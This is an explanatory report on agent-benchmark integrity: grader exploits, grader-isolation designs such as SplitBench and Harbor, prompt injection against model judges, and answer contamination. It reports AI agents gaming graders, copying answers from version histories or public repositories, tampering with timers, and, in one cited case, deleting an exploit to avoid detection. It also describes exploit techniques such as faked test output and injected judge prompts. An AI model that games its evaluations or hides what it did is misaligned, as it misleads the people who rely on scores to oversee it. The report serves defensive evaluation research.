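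On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, researchers had a model solve the task honestly after each repair and kept the repair only if the model passed. This check did not protect every valid approach. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. One repaired grader compared an agent's calculations with a reference so strictly that it rejected a legitimate variation of the statistical method.

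Zeng and colleagues added more safeguards. A reviewer looked for repairs that changed the meaning of the task, the new grader had to accept a set of earlier honest solutions, and a model then had to solve the task from scratch. Opus 5's honest pass rate was 93% on the original tasks. On the repaired tasks, it ended at 91% with these checks and 71% without them.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. The benchmark's makers would have to change the environment or drop the task.

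### An exploitable benchmark and an inflated score

The exploits BenchJack found in nine major benchmarks show how an agent could get a high score, but they don't by themselves show that published scores were obtained that way or are worthless. Most agents in published evaluations try to do the task and may never look for a flaw in the grader.

Estimates of how many tasks are exploitable also depend on what the attacker knows. BenchJack could pass nearly all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on the same benchmark without showing them the grader's code, and counted 13 exploitable tasks. Zeng and colleagues later counted 47. Both audits used the same three models and reported the same total of 3,632 successful attacks across five benchmarks, so the researchers probably counted tasks differently.

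The best direct evidence for the objection comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, a study that shares some of its authors with BenchJack. They examined submissions that had passed. For each one, an agent wrote new tests of the requirements in the task description and kept only those that the reference solution passed. If the submission failed such a test, a second agent checked that the description really called for the behaviour. The submissions to both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came from GPT-5.6 Sol:

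| Benchmark | Passes examined | Judged wrong | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |

BenchJack could get a near-perfect score on either benchmark, but the share of undeserved passes was almost four times as high on SWE-bench Pro. Knowing that a benchmark is exploitable is therefore little help in deciding how much to subtract from a score. The agents behind these passes hadn't necessarily cheated, since many wrong submissions overlook a case that the original tests don't cover. DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid this weakness, had an even higher share of undeserved passes, at 43.5% across several models.

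Some of the wrong verdicts behind these rates depend on how one reads a vague description. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the method that reused tests across submissions. The full audit agreed with only 49% of that version's rejections, which they attribute mainly to vague descriptions. The study measures how often wrong work passes, so it does not detect correct work that the agent merely looked up. An agent that copied the official repair would pass every new test, because the reference solution has to pass them too.

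For a flaw to inflate a score, an agent has to use it on a task that it would otherwise have failed:

inflation = share of tasks exposed × share of those on which the agent uses the flaw × share of those it would otherwise have failed

Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench Verified from the version history, or about 100 of the 500 tasks. Its score fell by only 26 tasks in the corrected environment. If every task was exposed (100%), the model copied answers on about 20% of the exposed tasks, and the drop in its score equaled about 26% of the copied answers. The inflation was therefore 100% × 20% × 26%, or 5.2 points. An audit before release estimates only the first factor, the share of tasks exposed, which sets an upper limit on the inflation.

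Agents do find shortcuts without being told to. IQuest-Coder-V1 did, and so did o3 in METR's observations. Wang and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after running it, to avoid detection. These cases show that agents sometimes exploit weaknesses unprompted, but not that they almost always do. In Shao and colleagues' fully labelled audits, very few of the misleading results came from faults in the grading.

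Auditing a benchmark is worthwhile even if no past scores have been proved wrong, because a later model may exploit a flaw that today's agents ignore. Repairs are also less disruptive before release, since a repaired benchmark is in effect a new one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. But an audit can't stop a developer from secretly giving an agent the answers, which Zhong and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

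### Giving a benchmark a broken grader

Auditors can also test their quality checks by breaking a benchmark on purpose, for example by giving it a useless grader. If the broken benchmark still passes, passing the checks is little evidence that the original benchmark is sound.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests coding benchmarks before using them. An agent builds the benchmarks from the company's own code, and GPT-5.5 grades each submission out of 100 by comparing it with the change Meta's programmers made. The agent accepts a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five percentage points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. A person then reviews the decision.

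The researchers re-marked four models' work on about 50 tasks with five broken graders:

| Grader | Pass rate, strongest / weakest model | Model pairs in the expected order | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73% / 64% | 5 of 5 | None, under a relaxed rule |
| Compares work with the wrong task's solution | 0% / 0% | 0 of 5 | Both |
| Reads the agent's account of its work but no code | 96% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Pass-rate range |
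| Has no reference solution | 100% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Pass-rate range |
| Scores by length alone | 65% / 54% | 3 of 5 | Order |
| Passes anything with at least 10 marks out of 100 | 100% / 98% | 5 of 5 | Pass-rate range |

The real grader also failed the usual five-point rule on this small sample, so Shahidi and colleagues used a more lenient rule they had fixed in advance. All five broken graders failed the lenient rule too. The usual checks also rejected a benchmark of trivial changes, on which every model passed more than 90% of the tasks.

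To find out how often luck could produce the expected order, they shuffled the results among the models within each task, so that no model was really better than another. The checks accepted at most 0.22% of these shuffled rankings on a single attempt, and at most 1.4% when the builder had five attempts. Reducing the required gap from five points to three raised the rate for five attempts to between 3.3% and 4.9%.

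The grader was also tested with worthless submissions. On 142 tasks, it always passed the programmers' own change and never passed a solution to another task, padding of the right length, or a change that only added comments. Submissions with half of the changed files passed 8–28% of the time, depending on the group of tasks.

The grader made more mistakes on ordinary work. Company engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five (9%) wrong. In all five, the grader had failed a submission for omitting details that were not in the task description. With so few verdicts, the true error rate could easily be half or twice as high. The engineers could also see the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

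Most worryingly, a grader with no access to any code ranked all the models correctly. It failed only because it passed too many submissions, and it would have passed with a pass mark of 94. A plausible ranking is therefore weak evidence that a grader measures the right thing. If stronger models are better at finding shortcuts, a benchmark that rewards shortcuts could also produce a plausible ranking.

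## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

When Wang and colleagues repaired benchmarks in which the agent and the grader share an environment, BenchJack kept finding new exploits. Security engineers avoid this problem with privilege separation. They split a system into parts, give each part only the access it needs, and make sure the part that makes the important decision doesn't depend on one an attacker could control.

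The agent needs the task and a place to work, and the tests need a copy of the finished work. Only the component that decides the verdict needs the expected answers, and it must ignore anything the agent's code could have faked, such as a line of test output reading "12 passed".

Programming contests had to protect their graders from submissions long before AI agents existed. In a 2021 survey cited by Houlamy and colleagues, Mareš recommended separating the trusted parts of a contest grader from the submissions and connecting the two through a narrow interface. But an agent may have changed anything on the computer it leaves for grading, whereas a contestant submits only a single program.

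### Grading where the agent worked

The simplest arrangement is to wait until the agent stops, copy the tests into its container and run them there. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, does this unless a task's author chooses otherwise. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the test script writes the score to a file inside the environment. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes a similar system that also runs the tests in the sandbox the agent modified. This lets the tests inspect anything the agent left there, including a running server or a changed system setting.

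Tests that run in the agent's environment depend on whatever the agent left there. In one attack on a Terminal-Bench task, the agent left the tests unchanged but replaced the program that downloads files. When the test script later used that program to fetch its testing software, it got a version that reported success whether or not the agent had completed the task.

METR's Task Standard, another framework, also grades in the agent's container but runs the scoring code under a different user account. AISI warns that a capable model may gain full control of its container, which would make the separate account a weak barrier.

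### A fresh container that still runs the agent's code

Harbor (2026) introduced a stronger option in May. The task's author lists the files that count as the agent's work, and Harbor copies only those into a new sandbox and runs the tests there. Tools the agent altered and programs it left running in the background are not carried over. But this means the tests can't check a running process, and the agent has to save everything that should be graded in a listed location.

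Terminal-Bench 3.0 grades this way and keeps the copied files, so its maintainers can repair a faulty test and regrade old attempts without running the agents again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires new runs, regrading or neither. Repairing a grader after release is therefore much less disruptive, although changes to the agent's environment still make old runs obsolete.

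A fresh container also catches honest mistakes. PaperBench asks agents to submit a script that reproduces a research paper's results. UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* has the harness rerun the script in a clean sandbox, because the script might depend on software or files that exist only on the agent's machine.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much protection a separate container gives on their 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 passed by cheating when they told it to:

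| What the attacker knew | Original grader | Separate container | Separate container and up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader to a separate container defeated most of the known exploits. The same rounds of repair without the move left those exploits working 82% of the time. But the move barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader's code, because the tests still had to run the agent's program, which could mislead them from inside the new container.

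SWE-bench's harness applies the agent's changes in a fresh container but reads the result from the test log, and those changes can include a settings file that alters the log. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness's developers acknowledge in a code comment that a submission can print passing results. The harness detects this only if the test command also ends with an error.

One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, shows how many things such a grader can wrongly rely on. At first, the harness copied the whole project folder into the new container, including tests the agent could have replaced. The repair agent changed the harness to copy only a single file and added its own tests. The attacker then disabled the function those tests used to compare numbers, and later its replacement. After further repairs, all three of Opus 5's attacks on the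 final version failed.

The choice of files to copy affects results across the whole benchmark. Opus 5's success rate with the grader's code was 86.6% when the repair agent couldn't change the list of files to copy, and 63.1% when it could.

### SplitBench, step by step

SplitBench also uses a fresh environment, but it determines the verdict outside that environment. Houlamy and colleagues explain this design with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent has to change the interpreter (the program that runs the code) for ABS, a small scripting language, so that users can take every second character of a text. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must then return `"ace"`.

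1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out any expressions it likes, but these trials don't count.
2. Once that environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the project's files with the originals and records the changes. It ignores changes to test files and any compiled leftovers.
3. SplitBench applies the recorded changes to a clean copy of the project and builds the interpreter.
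4. In a fresh environment without network access, a small program called the adapter receives a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but none of the expected results.
5. The adapter runs each expression and returns what came out, without judging it.
6. SplitBench checks that this reply has the right format and isn't too large.
7. A trusted component called the Oracle, which runs outside that environment, compares the returned values with the expected ones.

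In the original benchmark, the input `"abcdef"[::2]` and its expected result `"ace"` are in the same test file, and the test runs in the same process as the agent's code. In SplitBench, even if the agent's code took over the whole test environment, including the adapter, it could only return values, so a message that the tests passed would have no effect. To pass the ABS task, the code has to return the right results for all 109 inputs, which normally requires a working interpreter.

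If the agent's work is just data, SplitBench doesn't need to run anything. For example, in a Terminal-Bench chess task, the agent looks at a picture of a board and writes the winning moves to a file, and the Oracle compares the file with the correct answer.

SplitBench also starts each group of tests from its own copy of the environment. For example, another Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that works in both Python and C. The original grader ran the Python version first, so that version could replace the C program with one that printed the expected answer. SplitBench runs the C test in a separate copy, so the replacement doesn't affect it.

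The agent's code can target the Oracle, because the Oracle has to read that code's output. In an early version of one converted task, the Oracle used a number from the output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have crashed the machine. An agent reviewing the conversion found the flaw, and Houlamy and colleagues then put a memory limit on every Oracle.

### Converting two benchmarks

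Houlamy and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 convert tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. One agent rewrote how a task was graded, and another reviewed the result by trying to break it. The reviewer asked for changes in 173 of the 180 finished conversions and found at least one security problem in 67 of them. The median cost was about $10 per task at public prices, not counting the agents that coordinated the work or later changes to the rules.

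The 180 conversions cover 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and 112 of DeepSWE's 113. Houlamy and colleagues checked whether they grade like the originals by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then running both graders on the same files. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In another five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes.

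The agreement figure leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of a mistake in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower it to 98.2%. Of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, 87 still rely on the original test software to report whether old features work. An agent could forge that report, but this alone wouldn't earn a pass, because the Oracle still checks the values from the new feature.

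### What the attacks showed

The converting agents also prepared 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than the original graders' result, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack prepared for it, whereas nothing required the original graders to fail.

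A second campaign was a fairer test of SplitBench. Opus 5.5 attacked each finished conversion twice, without ever seeing the expected answers. In one attack it knew only SplitBench's general design, and in the other it also had the task's grading code.

| | Design only | Design and grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
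| Passed with publicly available answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

In one task with a weak test, the agent had to count the tokens (word fragments) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. In one of the faked implementations, the agent was supposed to add new statistics to a data library. Its code called another library that already had those statistics, so the values were right even though the agent hadn't written the requested code.

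Houlamy and colleagues told the attacking model not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, because its safeguards otherwise stopped it. The safeguards still ended 53 of the 360 attempts. The fact that the attacks found no flaws is therefore good evidence that SplitBench reaches its verdicts in a sound way, but little evidence that the sandbox is secure. The researchers checked the sandbox by reading the code.

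In a similar campaign against the original graders, attacks triggered the safeguards far more often, and only 96 finished. The original graders passed 71 of these, but SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

SplitBench's 25% success rate for attackers isn't directly comparable with the 63% that Zeng and colleagues reported for their hardened graders. Zeng and colleagues' attackers could read the test scripts, which often contain the expected answers. The tasks also differed. Weak tests allowed attacks on SplitBench to succeed on 34 tasks, 29 of which came from Terminal-Bench. Those 29 were 43% of the converted Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with about 4% for DeepSWE. Attacking only the Terminal-Bench tasks would therefore have produced a considerably higher success rate, because of their weak tests rather than a flaw in SplitBench.

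### How the frameworks compare

AISI's Inspect is hard to rank because so much depends on the benchmark's author. Its scoring code runs outside the sandbox, so the author can keep the expected answers and compute the score there. But when the scoring code needs to run the agent's program, it typically runs it in the sandbox where the agent worked, which may contain files and tools that the agent has changed. PaperBench's design shows that an author can do better within the same framework.

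Harbor proposed its own way of separating tests from verdicts in October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders. The new Rewardkit Worker, part of Harbor's package for writing graders, runs the submitted code under a restricted user account so that the grader can judge its output separately. Unlike in SplitBench, the expected answers stay in the same container as the submitted code, protected only by file permissions, and a task's tests share that container. Authors must also opt in to the Worker. If their grader still relies on the submitted program's own success signal, the program can fake it.

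| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | Tests in that container |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code there, under another user account |
| Inspect, typical use | The agent's sandbox | Scoring code outside, using results from the sandbox |
| SWE-bench's harness | A fresh container | A test log that the agent's code can influence |
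| Harbor, separate verifier | A fresh container | Tests in that container |
| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | A fresh container, under a restricted account | A grader in that container, under another account |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each group of tests | The Oracle, outside |

Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker, which may be easier for an existing benchmark than switching frameworks. SplitBench gives stronger protection but rules out some kinds of task.

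### What separation can't settle

A secure grader still applies the standard the task's author wrote, even if that standard is flawed. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined six standard ways of isolating a grader. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure on four of the seven kinds of integrity they defined. None of the six helped when a grader counted an error as a pass, or when its criteria accepted work that didn't fulfil the task. Criteria that accept such work require better tests, while counting errors as passes is easy to fix with a stricter rule. SplitBench, for example, fails any test in which the agent's code crashes.

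Two reported runs on Terminal-Bench 3.0 got full marks from an isolated grader. In one, the task was to write a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. The agent's file contained a setting that switched off part of the check, and the grader rebuilt the project with that setting still on.

In the other task, the agent had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset belonged together. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. A grader that compares outputs can't catch this, because the output is correct. Another agent got the same score by analysing the data. An evaluator needs a record of how each agent got its answer to tell such runs apart. Zheng and colleagues' system keeps this record outside the agent's control. It identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a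 detector that read only transcripts.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access but tells them not to look for solutions. Its maintainers call this "surprisingly effective" but give no figures, and they later removed two tasks because solutions had become public. SplitBench's list of permitted sites doesn't keep agents from finding a solution if one of those sites hosts it.

Houlamy and colleagues didn't convert 22 tasks. Eight had problems such as excessive size or a reference solution that failed its own tests. SplitBench couldn't support the other 14, all from Terminal-Bench. Five of these needed special system privileges, four set a speed target, three required a running process, and two required results outside the folders that SplitBench could copy. A benchmark without these 14 tasks would be harder to cheat, but it would no longer test whether an agent can set up a working server.

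Speed is difficult to grade because measuring it requires a timer, which the agent may be able to tamper with. KernelBench originally timed programs with an ordinary Python function that the submitted code could replace, much as o3 did in the case from METR. Zhong and colleagues suggest running the timer in a separate process that the agent can't modify.

Zeng and colleagues did this on 53 KernelBench tasks and also moved the grader to its own container. Opus 5's success rate without the grader's code fell from 93% to 3%, and then to zero after repairs. With the code, it still succeeded 81% of the time. A clock outside the environment would be harder to fake, but it would also count the time spent starting the program and transferring data, which could hide small differences in speed.

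### When a model has to judge the work

Some work, such as a research report, has no single correct output, so evaluators often have a language model judge it. They can keep the judge's instructions and scoring guide away from the agent, but the judge still has to read what the agent wrote. The judge receives its instructions and the submission together as text, so it can follow a sentence in the submission as if it were an instruction, which researchers call prompt injection.

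Agents may well try it, since hundreds of them looked for ways to fool a judge during the ExploitGym incident.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that adding a short phrase to the end of a text can raise its score regardless of its quality. Phrases developed on a small open model also worked on much larger ones, so an attacker doesn't need access to the judge. In other studies, researchers inserted text into scientific papers and had models review them. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), several models gave weak papers higher scores and toned down their criticism. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that hidden instructions could turn a rejection into an acceptance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models whose scores rose.

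A submission can also sway a judge without containing any instruction. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) presents BITE, a program that changes the style of an answer but keeps its content, and learns from the judge's scores which changes raise them. The changes also got past defences meant to detect or correct for them. An agent trained on one judge's scores could plausibly learn the same tricks without anyone intending it.

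Most of this evidence concerns paper reviews and general writing, so the success rates may not carry over to agent benchmarks. It still gives some idea of which defences are worth having.

Running the judge outside the agent's environment, a form of privilege separation, blocks attacks on the judge's own instructions. According to the survey, these attacks were on average 15 percentage points more effective than attacks through the submitted text.

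Evaluators can also limit what the judge reads. In AISI's PaperBench design, the harness reruns a script and gives the judge the results, so the agent can't get credit just by claiming to have reproduced a paper. Meta's experiment with broken graders showed that such claims are weak evidence.

Filters are less dependable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) tested filters for unusual text, embedded commands and unsuitable content. Each filter let many attacks through, and one type of attack still succeeded about 42% of the time with all the defences combined. Filters that look for commands also miss text that misleads the judge without containing a command. For such text, the study recommends comparing the verdicts of several models.

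Suppose a submission has a probability *p* of fooling each of three judges, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that it fools at least two is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If three judges each have a 20% chance of being fooled, independently of one another, a majority vote has a 10.4% chance, roughly half the risk. If all three share the same weakness, the risk stays at 20%. A vote should therefore work better against BITE, which found different weaknesses in each judge, than against phrases that fool many models.

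Inspect can combine judges in this way. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* also describes an option to keep each judge's score instead of only the combined verdict. Evaluators can then find the submissions on which the judges disagreed and have a person read them.

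## Writing tasks whose answers cannot be looked up

Even a tamper-proof grader will pass a copied answer. Benchmark makers therefore also try to keep agents from finding answers, either by hiding the answers or by writing tasks so new that nobody has published answers to them.

### Encrypted files and canary strings

AI developers collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages. If a crawler copies a benchmark's answer file, the developer may train its next model on the answers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends encrypting the file and publishing the key beside it, so that crawlers collect only scrambled text but researchers can still unlock the file in seconds. A password-protected zip file is enough, but compression without a password is not, because some crawlers unpack compressed files.

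This takes almost no effort, but it only prevents accidents. Jacovi and colleagues assumed that everyone involved wants clean test data, and they left the problem of adversaries to other researchers. An agent that finds the file can also read the key and decrypt the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. Keeping the key secret would prevent this, but then nobody else could run the benchmark.

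One person can also undo the protection by posting an unlocked copy, just as re-uploads got around GPQA's access rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that a model can reproduce such questions. The study tested four base models, which have had no training as assistants. It gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set word for word, and 96.3% of HumanEval, an openly published set of programming problems. The other three models reproduced no complete GPQA question.

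Marking every reproduced question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. That correction is probably too harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions anyway.

A canary string is a long random marker that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. *BetterBench* (2024) notes that the string can also help show which developers trained on the data. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced a canary string. But blog posts about benchmarks contain the string too, so a model can learn it without seeing a test question.

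Developers don't have to filter by canary string. According to the post, Google ignores the strings and uses other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is there. This should catch copies from which someone has deleted the string. Filtering by canary as well makes sense because it would catch discussions and transcripts that contain the string but don't quote a question. Neither method affects what an agent reads during a test, although an evaluator could have the harness block any page that contains the string.

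### Private test sets

If the questions never go online, neither a crawler nor an agent can copy them. But information about an answer can reach a model in other ways. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes and argue that holding a test back closes only the first:

| What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | A question and its answer are in the training data | Keep the item private |
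| The source of the item | A private medical test draws on published case reports | Write questions that combine several sources |
| A later outcome | A question asks for a prediction that has since come true | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| The pattern | A new word problem resembles thousands of old ones | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| The answer, during the test | An agent finds the solution in a file or on the web | Isolate the agent and review its transcript |

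The boundaries are less clear in practice. Two outside coders who applied the scheme to published documents often disagreed about which of its parts were relevant. The main point still holds for agents. Frontier Science would have had much the same problem even if its questions had been secret, because the papers behind them were public.

The benchmark's makers usually hold the private set. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions, so outsiders have to trust that the questions are clear and the answers right. Outside researchers found the faults in τ-bench by examining its tasks and grader, which they couldn't have done with a private test.

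*Know2Guess* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a trusted organisation pairs a public set of questions with a hidden one, refreshes the hidden set from recent sources and publishes the old questions after a delay. Outsiders can then check the old questions, but by then people may have relied on the scores for months.

A private test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if its questions never leak, because developers keep the changes that raise their scores. Bean and colleagues compare this to overusing a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer submits 27 variants to a private test of 500 questions. If each would score 50% on average and luck affects them independently, the best will score about 54.5%. A leading laboratory did try 27 private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published the best result.

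### What the model's owner sees

An evaluator who tests a proprietary model normally sends each question to the developer's servers, which receive it as plain text. Jacovi and colleagues consider a test compromised after one such run unless the developer promises not to train on the data. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which contains private screenshots, rules out running its private set without an adequate guarantee against retention or misuse. An evaluator has no easy way to verify such a promise. Testing an agent also reveals more than testing a chatbot, because the servers receive the files and tool results from every step, along with any solution the agent works out.

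*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. The test runs in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running it can't read the contents. Both sides first check a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The developer then sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and the evaluator receives only overall scores before the enclave shuts down. In a pilot, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

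The evaluator still has to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to work together to break the encryption. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the protection depended heavily on the chip makers. The method would also be hard to use with a search agent, because code in the enclave isn't supposed to send anything out and live web searches would reveal parts of the questions.

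### A fixed collection instead of the live web

An evaluator can have agents search a fixed set of documents instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions and answers but doesn't list the pages that support the answers.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for supporting evidence. It found none for 124 questions, and for another 137 at least one page could not be downloaded. Fourteen students then checked whether the evidence led to the answer and looked for more where it didn't. This took over 400 hours and left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that Google returned for parts of each question, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

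About a third of BrowseComp's questions were dropped, leaving those for which o3 or a student could find evidence. The remaining questions may be easier than the dropped ones, so scores on the reduced set aren't directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

Because every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can measure the effects of the agent and its search tool separately. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the keyword search, but 93.5% when it received the right documents directly. Two companies that test their models with different search tools could therefore report very different scores for equally good models.

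A small collection built around the questions might also make searching too easy. To check, Chen and colleagues enlarged it nearly a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents. With the better search tool, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1-32B's from 10.4% to 8.3%. These weak agents ran fewer than two searches per question, so the result may not apply to stronger ones. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version with 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers built independently.

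A fixed collection of pages keeps leaked answers from an agent only if the collection contains none and the agent has no other connection to the web. Searching Google for parts of a benchmark question is likely to turn up such leaks, so pages added this way need checking. Even a collection without leaks can't prevent an agent from remembering the answer.

### Questions about the last 90 days

Agents can answer many BrowseComp questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any tools, got 44.5% of them right in at least one of four tries. Agents with search often seemed to be checking their guesses. In more than half of their queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result.

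In another test, the researchers left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly for confirmation and reach wrong answers when they find none. Different instructions may explain part of the drop, because the instructions for the version without tools included a request to commit to a best guess and the standard search instructions didn't.

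Their new benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old when they wrote the benchmark. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and dropped famous events because a model might learn about those quickly. Paid writers built a question around each remaining event. Checkers confirmed the evidence, looked for other possible answers, and removed any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

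Every model scored below 2% without search. When 11 models were given search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but the drops in its results range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6.

Some of that drop occurs because agents can't answer the new questions from memory, and some may occur because the new questions are harder. A separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time, but the new questions could still be harder for agents. For example, all the agents used the same search service, which might rank new and obscure pages poorly.

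A simple calculation gives a rough idea of memory's share. Suppose an agent remembers the answers to a fraction *m* of BrowseComp and finds a fraction *s* of the others by searching. Its score is then

*B* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*, so *s* = (*B* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If the new questions are just as easy to search for and memory is no help with them, the agent should score about *s* on LiveBrowseComp. The paper has the necessary figures for six models:

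| Model | BrowseComp score (*B*) | Right from memory (*m*) | Expected without memory (*s*) | Actual LiveBrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 44.5% | 29% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 22.5% | 50% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 25.5% | 50% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 21.3% | 48% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 19.7% | 51% | 30.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 23.3% | 58% | 33.9% |

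Remembered answers explain almost all of the drop for MiniMax M2.5 and about 30% to 50% of it for the other five. These estimates may be too high, because *m* counts a question as remembered even if only one of four tries was right. They may also be too low, because *m* doesn't count vague memories, such as the right country or decade, that help an agent search more effectively.

Remembered answers account for a large part of the gap, but usually less than half. The rest could come from partial memory or from questions that are harder for agents. To find out which, researchers could write similar questions about older facts that the models also don't know. If agents do better on those, recent pages are probably harder for them to find.

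The paper also concludes that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on fresh questions, but the evidence is thin. BrowseComp's rank correlation was 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. With only 11 models, a difference that small could easily be chance.

Fresh questions are expensive because each one needs a writer and several checkers, and models trained a few months later may know the answers. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where agents have found answers to other benchmarks, and several appear in the paper with their answers. Jacovi and colleagues had already called this approach an expensive game of cat and mouse.

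### Generated and altered tasks

Writing new tasks takes much less work with a program than by hand. For example, a program can draw a random map of 30 cities, set the task of finding the shortest route between two of them and calculate the answer. Because the map is new, nobody can have posted the answer online. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites benchmarks that generate logic puzzles this way.

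The method works best where a program can calculate or check the answer. Realistic software bugs and good research questions are much harder to generate. An agent that can predict the generator's choices, for instance from a visible seed, can skip the intended work. A model may also have practised on so many similar tasks that it recognises the pattern. Angulo and colleagues recommend scoring the model on both the original tasks and versions with different names, numbers or irrelevant details. If the score drops on the altered versions by more than chance would explain, the model may have relied on familiarity.

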